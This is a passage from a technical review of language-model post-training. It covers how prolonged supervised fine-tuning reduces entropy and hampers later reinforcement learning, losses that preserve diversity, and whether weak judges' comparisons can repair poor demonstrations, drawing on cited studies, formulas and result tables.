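where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gives two tokens a probability of one half each has an entropy of 0.69 nats at that position, and one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056. The SFT loss is lowest when every demonstrated token has a probability of one. Repeated passes over the same demonstrations therefore push entropy towards zero, even at positions where another token would have served as well.

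Low entropy can slow reinforcement learning for the same reason that rare answers are slow to reinforce. If a model chooses between two continuations and gives the rewarded one probability $p$, the expected policy-gradient step is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, about 25 times smaller.

The training step is as small when the good option has probability $p = 0.01$ as when it has $p = 0.99$. This does no harm at 0.99, where the model has little left to learn, but at 0.01 it slows the correction of a model that long SFT has made confident in the wrong choice. Raising the good option's probability from 1% to 50% takes about eight times as long as raising it from 10% to 50%.

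Most of the experiments on this problem use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, training learns nothing from that group. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the expected variance of the rewards in a group of $g$ answers, each correct with probability $p$:

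$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_G^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

With groups of eight answers, the probability $p$ that an answer is correct has to exceed about 0.083 before most groups contain a correct one. At $p = 0.02$, about 85% of groups contain only failures. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which enlarges the steps from rare successes but has no effect on groups without any. Even with this scaling, the average step at $p = 0.01$ is about 18 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$.

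Reward models in RLHF give graded scores, so exact ties are rare. But if a model's answers are nearly identical, the differences between their scores may be mostly noise, and dividing by the scores' small standard deviation would magnify that noise.

### Better scores before, worse scores after

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of whether SFT scores predict performance after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks, using more than a million GPU hours. The demonstrations were worked solutions from stronger reasoning models. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a checkable reward and no KL penalty, so the results can't be explained by a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference policy.

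In one setting, which started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, models with better scores after SFT tended to score better after reinforcement learning, but a straight-line fit from SFT score to final score explained only 43% of the variation in final scores ($R^2 = 0.43$).

One of those causes was repetition. Mistral NeMo 12B's SFT score rose for up to four epochs on the same demonstrations, but its final score stopped improving after two. Training Llama on varied examples instead of repeated ones lowered its SFT score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by about 5% but raised its final score by about 6%.

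Some repetition still helped. For the same amount of computation, two epochs on half of the examples usually produced a better model than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

SFT scores were also misleading when models were trained on the shortest solutions. The scores rose faster than with randomly selected solutions, but the final scores were clearly lower. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, which makes them easy to imitate but less useful for learning to reason. Many methods for selecting SFT data favour such examples.

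Qwen3 4B showed the clearest conflict between scores before and after reinforcement learning. SFT greatly improved the model's initial scores, but repeated SFT lowered its scores after reinforcement learning, sometimes substantially below what reinforcement learning achieved without SFT. The choice of demonstrations also mattered. A mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest solutions produced the best Qwen3 model in the study.

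Qwen3 4B was also the only base model among the three. The Llama and Mistral models were their developers' instruction-tuned versions, which had already learned to act as assistants. The experiments on those two measure the effect of extra SFT on mathematical reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about the usual first stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

### What 32 epochs do to a model

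In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside an over-trained model. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model on mathematics, saved checkpoints after 2 and 32 epochs, and then trained both with the same reinforcement learning, using a checkable reward. The averages in the table cover five mathematics benchmarks and three tests of other kinds of knowledge and reasoning.

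| SFT before RL | Entropy per token | MATH-500 pass@1 | Pass@k minus pass@1 | Average before RL | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points | 10.0% | 14.9% |

If every token were a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.184 would mean that the model gives the likelier option a probability of about 95.5%, and an entropy of 0.024 would mean about 99.6%. The difference accumulates with each token, so over a 200-token answer, an entropy of 0.024 corresponds to about 120 equally likely answers and 0.184 to about $10^{16}$, most of which presumably differ only in wording.

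The 32-epoch model was slightly more likely than the other model to solve a problem in one attempt, but with several attempts it solved fewer problems (27.0% against 30.5%). Reinforcement learning works largely by increasing the frequency of answers that a model already sometimes gives, so the 32-epoch model had correct answers to reinforce on fewer problems.

The $p(1-p)$ calculation fits the measurements during reinforcement learning less well, so vanishing gradients are an incomplete explanation. If the over-trained model had simply received weaker feedback, its gradients should have been smaller. They were much larger throughout training, yet its weights changed less and its reward improved less.

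Liu and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of plasticity, meaning that a neural network becomes less able to learn from new training after long training on something else. The 32-epoch model's weights had moved much further from the base model, with sharp spikes in a small share of them. The researchers think that, as a result, small changes to the weights have abrupt effects, so a large gradient doesn't lead to steady progress. The optimiser may also contribute. Common optimisers rescale each gradient by its recent size, so large gradients that keep changing direction mostly cancel out.

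A repair experiment gives stronger evidence that the weights are at fault. Liu and colleagues averaged the over-trained model with the base model, weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

They then found the tokens on which SFT had most changed the model's confidence, identified the neurons that contributed most to those predictions, and reset those neurons to their base-model values.

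The repaired model was much worse at first, averaging 5.4%, but reinforcement learning raised its average to 17.5%, compared with 14.9% without the repair. Merging alone brought the final average to 17.0%, so the neuron reset added only half a point. The repair slightly raised even the two-epoch model's final average, from 17.0% to 17.6%, but lowered its mathematics average from 20.0% to 18.9%.

Over-training did not always lower the final score. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B to act as a customer-service agent that uses tools. Starting from the over-trained model again led to a lower score on retail tasks (70.3% against 78.3%), but it led to a higher score on airline tasks (19.9% against 16.1%). The mathematics runs were an extreme test, because they used a constant learning rate for 32 epochs and no weight decay, a common safeguard against large weights.

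*EvoLM* (2025), which developed the base model Liu and colleagues used for mathematics, covers the range between these extremes. It fine-tuned a smaller model on 100,000 examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Scores on tasks unlike the training data peaked at two to four epochs, and very long SFT limited further gains from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also added less as the number of unrepeated examples grew from 50,000 to 400,000. This may be only because a model that has already learned more has less room to improve. Over-training is harmful only when it lowers the final score, as it did on Liu and colleagues' mathematics tests.

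### When the best checkpoint becomes the worst start

Aphale and Liu use the term "rank inversion" for cases where the checkpoints that score best after SFT score worst after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, and ran the whole procedure with three random seeds.

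Longer SFT raised pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7%, but entropy at the point where the answer begins fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. Peak pass@10 during later reinforcement learning fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. In every seed, the checkpoint with the best SFT score was the worst starting point for reinforcement learning.

The size of that gap is doubtful. It is the difference between the best results from repeated tests on 40 problems, with 20 answers to each. In a more thorough evaluation, with 128 answers to each problem, the two starting points reached 59.7% and 55.3% after reinforcement learning, while the 1.9-epoch starting point reached 64.3%. Reinforcement learning lowered the pass@10 of all five Qwen models in that evaluation, so the training setup may not have suited this model well.

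A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no inversion. It solved between 35% and 41% of problems at the first attempt after SFT, and reinforcement learning slightly improved pass@10 from all four starting points. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to a shortage of groups with mixed rewards in Qwen's training. In one run, the 5.8-epoch Qwen model's pass@1 fell to 2.0% after 200 steps, so most groups would have contained no correct answer. DeepSeek stayed far above the 8.3% threshold.

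The formula explains why the Qwen model couldn't recover, but not why it got worse. Before reinforcement learning, that model had the highest pass@1 of the five, at more than twice the threshold. It also had the highest pass@10 in the thorough evaluation. Something else must have started the decline, perhaps the loss of plasticity that Liu and colleagues describe.

Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning did not help the over-trained model, which is unsurprising if the penalty keeps the model close to its over-trained starting point. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on tokens other than the demonstrated one, didn't help either.

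Too little SFT can also make reinforcement learning fail. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to run Python code while working on math problems. They started reinforcement learning from checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. Training from the 1-epoch and 16-epoch checkpoints eventually collapsed, while the 8-epoch checkpoint was a suitable starting point.

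The 1-epoch model had learned to call the tool often but not to use it well, and rewarding only final answers reinforced its poor tool use. In this kind of training, one program generates the answers and another computes the updates, and small numerical differences cause the two to calculate different probabilities for the same token. The 16-epoch model had a higher pass@1 than the 8-epoch model, but this mismatch was about five times as large.

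Cheng and colleagues think this model had overfitted to its teacher, which made it more likely to write extremely improbable tokens. This problem differs from low entropy, although the same long SFT may cause both. Their setup was also fragile in other ways, since training collapsed when they used each batch of answers for four updates instead of one.

The right amount of SFT depends on the task. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained models to navigate software screens, started reinforcement learning from models that had received one to five epochs of SFT. The model with one epoch began with the lowest rewards but learned faster and ended with the highest. Cheng and colleagues needed more than one epoch because their model had to learn a new way of working before reinforcement learning could improve it.

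Meta also reported this problem in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), writing that "SFT and DPO can over-constrain the model", restricting exploration during reinforcement learning and lowering accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta used Llama models to label the difficulty of its data, removed more than half of it as too easy, and ran a light SFT stage on the rest. For its largest model, Behemoth, it removed 95% of the SFT data. It also made DPO a light final stage for improving response quality.

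This is evidence that the concern affected the design of a major system, but the announcement includes no measurements that isolate the effect of changing the amount of SFT. Meta also changed the difficulty of the data, the order of the stages and the selection of prompts for reinforcement learning, any of which could have contributed to the improvement it reports.

### Choosing where to stop

Running reinforcement learning from every SFT checkpoint would show which is best, but it takes a lot of compute. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues looked for measures that need less compute and found two that predict the results of reinforcement learning better than the SFT score does. One is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which eventually rises sharply as a model overfits, even while the model's test scores keep improving. The other is pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in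 64 attempts.

They tested how well each measure ranked models trained on different numbers of examples and epochs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering. For Llama, the SFT score's rank correlation with the final result was 0.75, compared with 0.94 for held-out loss and 0.95 for pass@64. For Mistral, the correlations were 0.78, 0.90 and 0.92.

Held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because each dataset has its own typical loss. Pass@64 can be used for this, and its rankings of such models had correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with their final scores, against about 0.7 for the SFT score. These correlations are high, but each test covered only 10 to 17 models. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues also left Qwen3 out of the prediction tests, although it had produced the sharpest conflict between SFT and final scores.

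The success of held-out loss is consistent with the theory that a low loss can't guarantee good coverage. A developer who compares checkpoints from a single dataset is using the loss to detect overfitting, which it can do well without guaranteeing coverage.

Pass@64 can also be a poor warning sign. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, it stayed between 89.7% and 93.2% for all five Qwen checkpoints before reinforcement learning, so it could hardly have been used to identify the worst one. Aphale and Liu propose measuring entropy before reinforcement learning, then stopping a run if entropy falls quickly in the early steps.

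Their own data show the limits of this method. In the run they used to calibrate it, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher entropy than the 1.9-epoch one, and its entropy fell by only 28% early in training, close to the 24% drop from the best starting checkpoint. Yet it reached the second-lowest pass@10 of the five checkpoints. Cheng and colleagues instead combined pass@k with answer length, which grew when the model imitated its teacher's habits without solving more problems.

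In preference learning, the closest substitute for pass@k would be to sample many answers from each checkpoint and compare the checkpoints by their highest reward-model score. This would measure whether a checkpoint can produce high-scoring answers, but a checkpoint could also do well because the reward model overrates some of its answers.

### SFT losses that preserve diversity

Instead of stopping early, developers can change the SFT loss. An obvious way to keep a model from becoming too confident is to add a bonus for entropy:

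$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) - \alpha \sum_t H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at the $t$-th token and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Reinforcement learning often uses such a bonus, because the reward shows whether the extra variety is any good. SFT has no such check. A bonus on every token encourages variety in the opening words of a solution, where it may be harmless, but also in the result of a multiplication, where only one answer is right.

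*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that applying an entropy bonus to every token lowered the average score from 51.3 to 50.4, while applying it only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy raised the average to 52.3. The paper's own method similarly raises entropy where the model is already uncertain and leaves it low where the model is sure.

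*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) also applies an entropy term selectively. This raised the average score after reinforcement learning on eight mathematics benchmarks by 2.06 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.20 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both already instruction-tuned. The gains are modest, but the method adds almost no computation.

Some changes to the loss improve the SFT model without preparing it for further training. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by $p$, the probability the model already gives that token. If training treats this weight as a constant, the size of the gradient on the demonstrated token's logit changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, which is as small for low-probability tokens as it is in reinforcement learning. The model therefore learns mainly from tokens that it already gives a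 reasonable probability, and DFT loses much of SFT's ability to teach it something new.

*PriFT* (2026) found that DFT produced a stronger SFT model than the ordinary loss, but that the model gained less from reinforcement learning, especially on pass@16. DFT had also reduced the model's entropy and moved it further from the pre-trained model than PriFT's method, which uses the pre-trained model's predictions to guide SFT. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the DFT start averaged 15.2% after reinforcement learning, compared with 14.9% for the 32-epoch start and 17.0% for ordinary SFT stopped after two epochs.

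*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the demonstrations, which someone else wrote, and the answers the model will write during reinforcement learning. Its method, PEAR, corrects for this mismatch by using the model's probabilities for the demonstrated text to reweight the SFT loss, over single tokens, blocks of tokens or whole answers. The paper reports gains in final pass@8 of up to 30 percentage points on AIME 2025, or about nine of the mathematics competition's 30 problems.

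Much of this work tests a loss on the same reasoning tasks that motivated it. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), an early paper on the subject, showed that a loss designed to avoid over-memorisation reduced forgetting and increased the benefit of sampling many answers. The paper left the effect on later reinforcement learning to future work.

### Direct tests with preference learning

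Too much fine-tuning could make RLHF less effective, much as it does GRPO, but direct evidence on preference learning is scarce. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues list DPO among the methods they did not study.

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) compared the two kinds of training from the same SFT checkpoints. They trained Qwen3 4B to find security flaws in code, and counted a success only if the model recognised both the flaw in the original code and its absence in the corrected version. Starting from five epochs of SFT instead of one raised the success rate by 34.9% in relative terms after DPO, and by 14.5% after ORPO (Hong and colleagues' method).

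The same amount of SFT was too much for GRPO. The model that started from the five-epoch checkpoint succeeded 9.1% less often, in relative terms, than the one that started from three epochs, and its success rate over eight attempts dropped sharply. Starting with no SFT was even worse. The best GRPO model in the study, trained with a more detailed reward, still beat the best DPO model, 21.1% to 16.9%.

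This difference makes sense because GRPO has to find good answers by sampling from the model, so it becomes less effective when the model stops varying its answers, whereas DPO is given good and bad answers in advance. In work of this kind, those answers usually come from stronger models, so longer SFT on a stronger model's answers may also bring the trained model closer to the pairs that DPO will use.

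But a language model chose the good answers in this experiment by comparing them with the known cause of each flaw, so the preference pairs reflected correctness rather than taste. The result shows that DPO can still work after long SFT, and even benefit from it, on a difficult skill with right answers. This may not hold for ordinary chat, where the model has less to learn from SFT.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on conversations from UltraChat, then trained them on the UltraFeedback comparisons. They varied the SFT learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, rather than the number of epochs. They lowered it from the usual $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama and $10^{-6}$ for Mistral.

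After DPO, the lower rate raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. With SimPO, it raised Llama's win rate from 23.5% to 28.5%, but Mistral's win rate on Arena-Hard, a harder test, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

The models trained at the usual rate were public checkpoints from another team, which weakens the comparison. The lower rate also slightly improved AlpacaEval scores before preference training, so these results favour gentler SFT but don't show that a better SFT score is misleading.

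Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary SFT lacks a term that keeps the model close to the base model, and they derived two alternative losses that restrain large changes. In a further experiment, both losses produced weaker models than ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate, but stronger ones after DPO. Before DPO, Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate was 6.7% with ordinary SFT and 6.2% and 6.5% with the alternative losses. After DPO, it was 21.5% with ordinary SFT and 23.1% and 23.6% with the alternatives. Llama's gains were under one point, and some scores on other tests fell.

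They also ran DPO from checkpoints saved early in SFT. The DPO results improved rapidly with the first SFT steps and had largely levelled off by about step 150. At 128 conversations per step, that is roughly 19,000 conversations, or a tenth of one pass through the dataset.

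## How far comparisons can repair poor demonstrations

Demonstrations become more likely to be bad as developers train models on tasks that people find hard to do well. Comparisons could repair bad demonstrations if judges can recognise better answers than the demonstrators can write. Experiments show that this works when the judge is reliable. When the judge is about as weak as the demonstrator, ordinary preference training achieves little, although the same judgements can still help to correct the demonstrations.

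### Small models as unreliable supervisors

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested the effects of poor demonstrations and poor comparisons separately. They used tasks with known answers so that they could measure the damage, and they used small language models to produce realistic mistakes.

The experiments used three tasks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and BIRD requires writing database queries, which a program can run and check. SaferPaca mixes 9,500 ordinary instructions with 500 safety-related ones that the model should refuse. GPT-4o compared the SaferPaca answers with reference answers.

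For each task, Ye and colleagues split the training set in half. They used the correct answers in the first half to train two copies of a small model, one to write demonstrations and one to judge pairs of answers. They then used SFT to train a larger base model on the demonstrator's answers to the prompts in the second half. Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on GSM8K and SaferPaca, and it supervised Llama 3 70B on BIRD. In a fourth setting, Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K.

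Each of the judge's training pairs contained a correct reference answer and a worse one from an unfinished version of the demonstrator. The judge may therefore have learned to recognise the style of the reference answers as well as their correctness. In use, however, it compared two answers from the larger model.

In all four settings, the larger model outperformed the small model whose demonstrations it was trained on. Burns and colleagues found the same in classification tasks in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. The larger model probably has much of the skill from pre-training, and demonstrations that are often right can bring it out. But the larger models also copied errors from the demonstrations. They did much better after SFT on correct answers instead, so preference learning had much to repair.

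### What DPO added

Ye and colleagues next ran several rounds of DPO. In each round, the current model generated six answers to every prompt, the researchers grouped them into three pairs, and the small judge picked a winner in each pair. They trained on only the 15% of judgements in which the judge was most confident. After one round, the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K was 36%, compared with 32% when they used every judgement.

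Even so, DPO added little or nothing to SFT in any of the four settings, and sometimes made the model worse. On GSM8K, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round to 34.1% after the fourth.

To find out whether the demonstrations or the comparisons caused the problem, Ye and colleagues replaced the small judge on GSM8K with an oracle, which checked answers against the known solution and always picked the better one. DPO then improved the model that had learned from weak demonstrations, and it helped more when the researchers first removed the incorrect demonstrations. Poor demonstrations therefore made DPO less effective, but it failed only when the comparisons were poor too.

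Three alternative losses meant to cope with noisy preferences did not solve the problem. After four rounds, models trained with them scored between 33.9% and 35.3% on GSM8K. Such methods often assume that wrong labels occur at random, but a weak judge tends to repeat the same kind of mistake.

All of this training used comparisons, but on GSM8K and BIRD the better answer was the correct one. The results on those tasks are therefore stronger evidence about repairing errors of fact and reasoning than about matters of taste.

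### Why no value of β was right

Ye and colleagues traced the failure to the penalty weight β. They varied β with the oracle, the small judge, and an even mixture of the two. With the oracle, a smaller β worked better, and models that moved further from the SFT model improved more. With the small judge, a small β led to over-optimisation because training reinforced the judge's mistakes, and only a narrow range of larger values gave any improvement. But a large β also keeps the model close to the errors it copied from its demonstrations.

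No single value of β resolves this, as the formula for the ideal policy shows. Suppose the SFT model makes a wrong answer nine times as likely as the right one on one question, and the judge prefers the right answer 70% of the time. On another question, the SFT model makes the right answer nine times as likely, but the judge prefers the wrong one 70% of the time. At β = 1, the ideal policy still ranks both pairs as the SFT model did, so the first error remains. At β = 0.1, it follows the judge on both, which corrects the first question but introduces an error on the second. Both rankings change at the same value of β, about 0.39. Lowering β helps overall only if the judge is right more often than the SFT model on the questions where they disagree.

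DPO's learning rate, a hundredth of the rate used for SFT, may also have limited the repair. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because the oracle's comparisons produced clear gains.

Some researchers have had more success with weak judges. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained judges with 125 million and 500 million parameters on a share of the human comparisons in HH-RLHF. The judges then labelled the remaining pairs. Larger models trained on the most confident 30% of these labels did better than models trained on human labels for all the pairs. The method they propose keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by

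$$2\,\sigma(m) - 1$$

where $m$ is the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers. A pair with equal scores counts for nothing, and a pair with a very large gap has a weight close to one.

Discarding less confident choices can't alone explain why these judges succeeded where Ye and colleagues' judge failed, because Ye and colleagues discarded them too. But the tasks differed. The answers in HH-RLHF did not come from a model that had copied the judge's errors, and the human labels were noisy. Afzali and colleagues also measured success by how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the SFT model's, which is an easier standard than solving a mathematics problem.

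### Using comparisons to correct the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues proposed using the judge's choices to improve the SFT dataset and then training a new model on it. Their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), repeats the following steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it did not train on.
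4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with those where the judge was most confident.
6. Fine-tune the base model from scratch on the revised dataset.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat a demonstration's mistakes on prompts it trained on and is more likely to do better than the demonstrator on new ones. On GSM8K and BIRD, the judge compared only pairs that led to different results, so no pair differed only in wording.

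A judge can improve the dataset even if it is often wrong. Let $g$ be the share of prompts for which the new answer is right and the demonstration wrong, and $h$ the share for which the reverse is true. If the judge picks the right answer with probability $q$, and there is no limit on replacements, the accuracy of the dataset changes by

$$q\,g - (1-q)\,h$$

Suppose a judge compares each demonstration with a new answer to the same prompt, and the preferred answer is kept. If only the new answer is correct on 20% of prompts, only the old answer is correct on 10%, and the judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time in both cases, accuracy rises by eight percentage points. If the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones, any judge that is right more than half the time improves the data.

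When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without asking a judge, performance fell on every task, although by the same arithmetic this should also help when $g$ is larger than $h$. They suggest that repeatedly training a model on its own unselected output may degrade it, an effect known as model collapse.

ILR outperformed DPO in all four settings. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Mistral 7B with Gemma 2B as its supervisor. In the middle row, the judge compared the model's answers with the original demonstrations, as in ILR, but the researchers used the judge's choices for DPO.

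| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of the model's answers | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on the model's answers against demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Changing the pairs made little difference to DPO, so ILR's advantage seems to come mainly from how it uses the judgements. DPO continues training a model that has already learned the errors, while ILR retrains the base model on data with fewer errors. After one round, ILR models were much further from the original SFT model than DPO models. Some of that distance probably comes from retraining itself, since two models trained separately will differ even when their training data is similar.

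ILR outperformed DPO by 3.8 points after four rounds, but required three fine-tuning runs per round. The improvement was larger on GSM8K with the 70B model. With an oracle as the judge, ILR raised the accuracy of the demonstrations to nearly that of a model trained on correct answers, and sometimes above it.

### People working against the clock

Ye and colleagues also tested ILR with human supervisors. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, spending one to two minutes on each, without looking anything up. The researchers also asked workers to compare pairs of answers, taking 30 seconds to a minute on each pair. They ran two rounds each of DPO and ILR on Llama 3 70B, collecting 1,000 comparisons per method per round. They measured the results with GPT-4o on AlpacaEval.

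ILR improved the model in both rounds. DPO improved it slowly when β was large. When β was small, DPO improved it quickly at first and then made no further progress.

In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions. One worker had described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped natural forest, and the comparison replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Workers accepted fewer new answers in the second round, so the gains may shrink with further rounds.

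The study's results looked most like the simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, not the simulated worst case, probably because everyday answers are easy to compare even in a hurry. A person who is short of time also makes different mistakes from one who doesn't understand the task. Part of the gain could have come from length, since the timed answers were short and GPT-4o compared answers without adjusting for length.

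The DPO baseline was also at a disadvantage. Workers compared answers only from models trained at β = 0.1, and the researchers reused these comparisons to train models at other values of β. In the second round, those models were therefore learning from answers they had not generated.

Neither the simulations nor the human study included PPO with a separate reward model, so the results may not apply to every form of RLHF. However, the simulations used a more complex form of DPO than usual, with new answers in each round and a separately trained judge to label them.

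### Learning from pairs of weak answers

In another set of experiments, weak answers were enough to improve a stronger model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that preference learning depends mainly on the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, which they call the delta, so the preferred answer need not be better than what the model already writes.

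The researchers first showed this by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, as the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed, at 6.1. The model had learned to add headings, but it could not learn from the pairs how many were enough.

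Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on general skills, starting with the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an openly documented model. Its developers had built their preference data by having GPT-4o judge answers from much larger models, and the annotation cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with about 265,000 pairs of answers from two small models, always labelling the larger model's answer as better. They measured performance by the average score on 11 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

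| Tülu 3 8B after | Average score | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.2 | – |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | several larger models |

Training on the best weak pairs matched training on the original data. Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly below the Tülu SFT model on GSM8K, yet training on its pairs raised Tülu's score from 76.0% to 81.5%. The recipe also raised OLMo 2 7B's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its developers' own pairs.

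A control experiment showed that it mattered which answer in each pair was preferred. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3 on eight benchmarks, when it was trained with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. SFT on the same answers lowered its score to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to see how much better the preferred answer should be than the rejected one. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Both answers became less probable during this training, and the researchers suspect that Tülu learned to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

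### Do the two findings conflict?

Geng and colleagues' main experiments started with good demonstrations from Tülu's SFT data, which included answers written by people and by GPT-4o. Their results therefore don't show that weak comparisons can repair poor demonstrations. The researchers also labeled the pairs without a weak judge, by treating the larger model's answer as the better one. These labels agreed with GPT-4o's choices 80.5% of the time.

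Their theory suggests a deeper reason for the different results. It concerns a simple classifier that learns from two teachers, one stronger than the other. The classifier, the teachers and the ideal solution $\theta^*$ are directions in a space of many dimensions, and a smaller angle to $\theta^*$ means fewer mistakes. Training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's, so the two effects cancel whenever the teachers agree. On average, the classifier moves in the direction

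$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the stronger teacher and $\theta_r$ the weaker one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the classifier and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. Training begins by improving the classifier if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

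Here $e_0$ is the component of the classifier's direction (scaled to length one) perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $e_v$ is the component of $v$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Both represent errors. The left side is the useful signal from the difference between the teachers. The right side is large when the stronger teacher's errors resemble the classifier's.

In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of a classifier with 80% accuracy and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the classifier.

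Related errors can easily reverse this. If the three accuracies stay the same and only the stronger teacher's errors are related to the classifier's, a cosine of 0.25 between them cancels the useful signal. At any higher cosine, training initially makes the classifier worse.

In Ye and colleagues' simulations, the judge and the demonstrator came from the same small base model and had trained on the same correct answers, so the judge probably misjudged many of the questions that the demonstrator got wrong. The larger model had copied the demonstrator's errors, so its errors probably resembled the judge's. The Qwen models that wrote Geng and colleagues' best pairs had no comparable connection with Tülu's demonstrations.

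This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither paper tests it directly. The nearest experiment is Ye and colleagues' DPO variant that compared the larger model's answers with its demonstrations. Under delta learning, always preferring the larger model's answers should help, because that model is better on average. Ye and colleagues instead let the weak judge decide each pair, and accuracy still declined. A cleaner test would compare two equally accurate judges, only one of them from the same model as the demonstrator.

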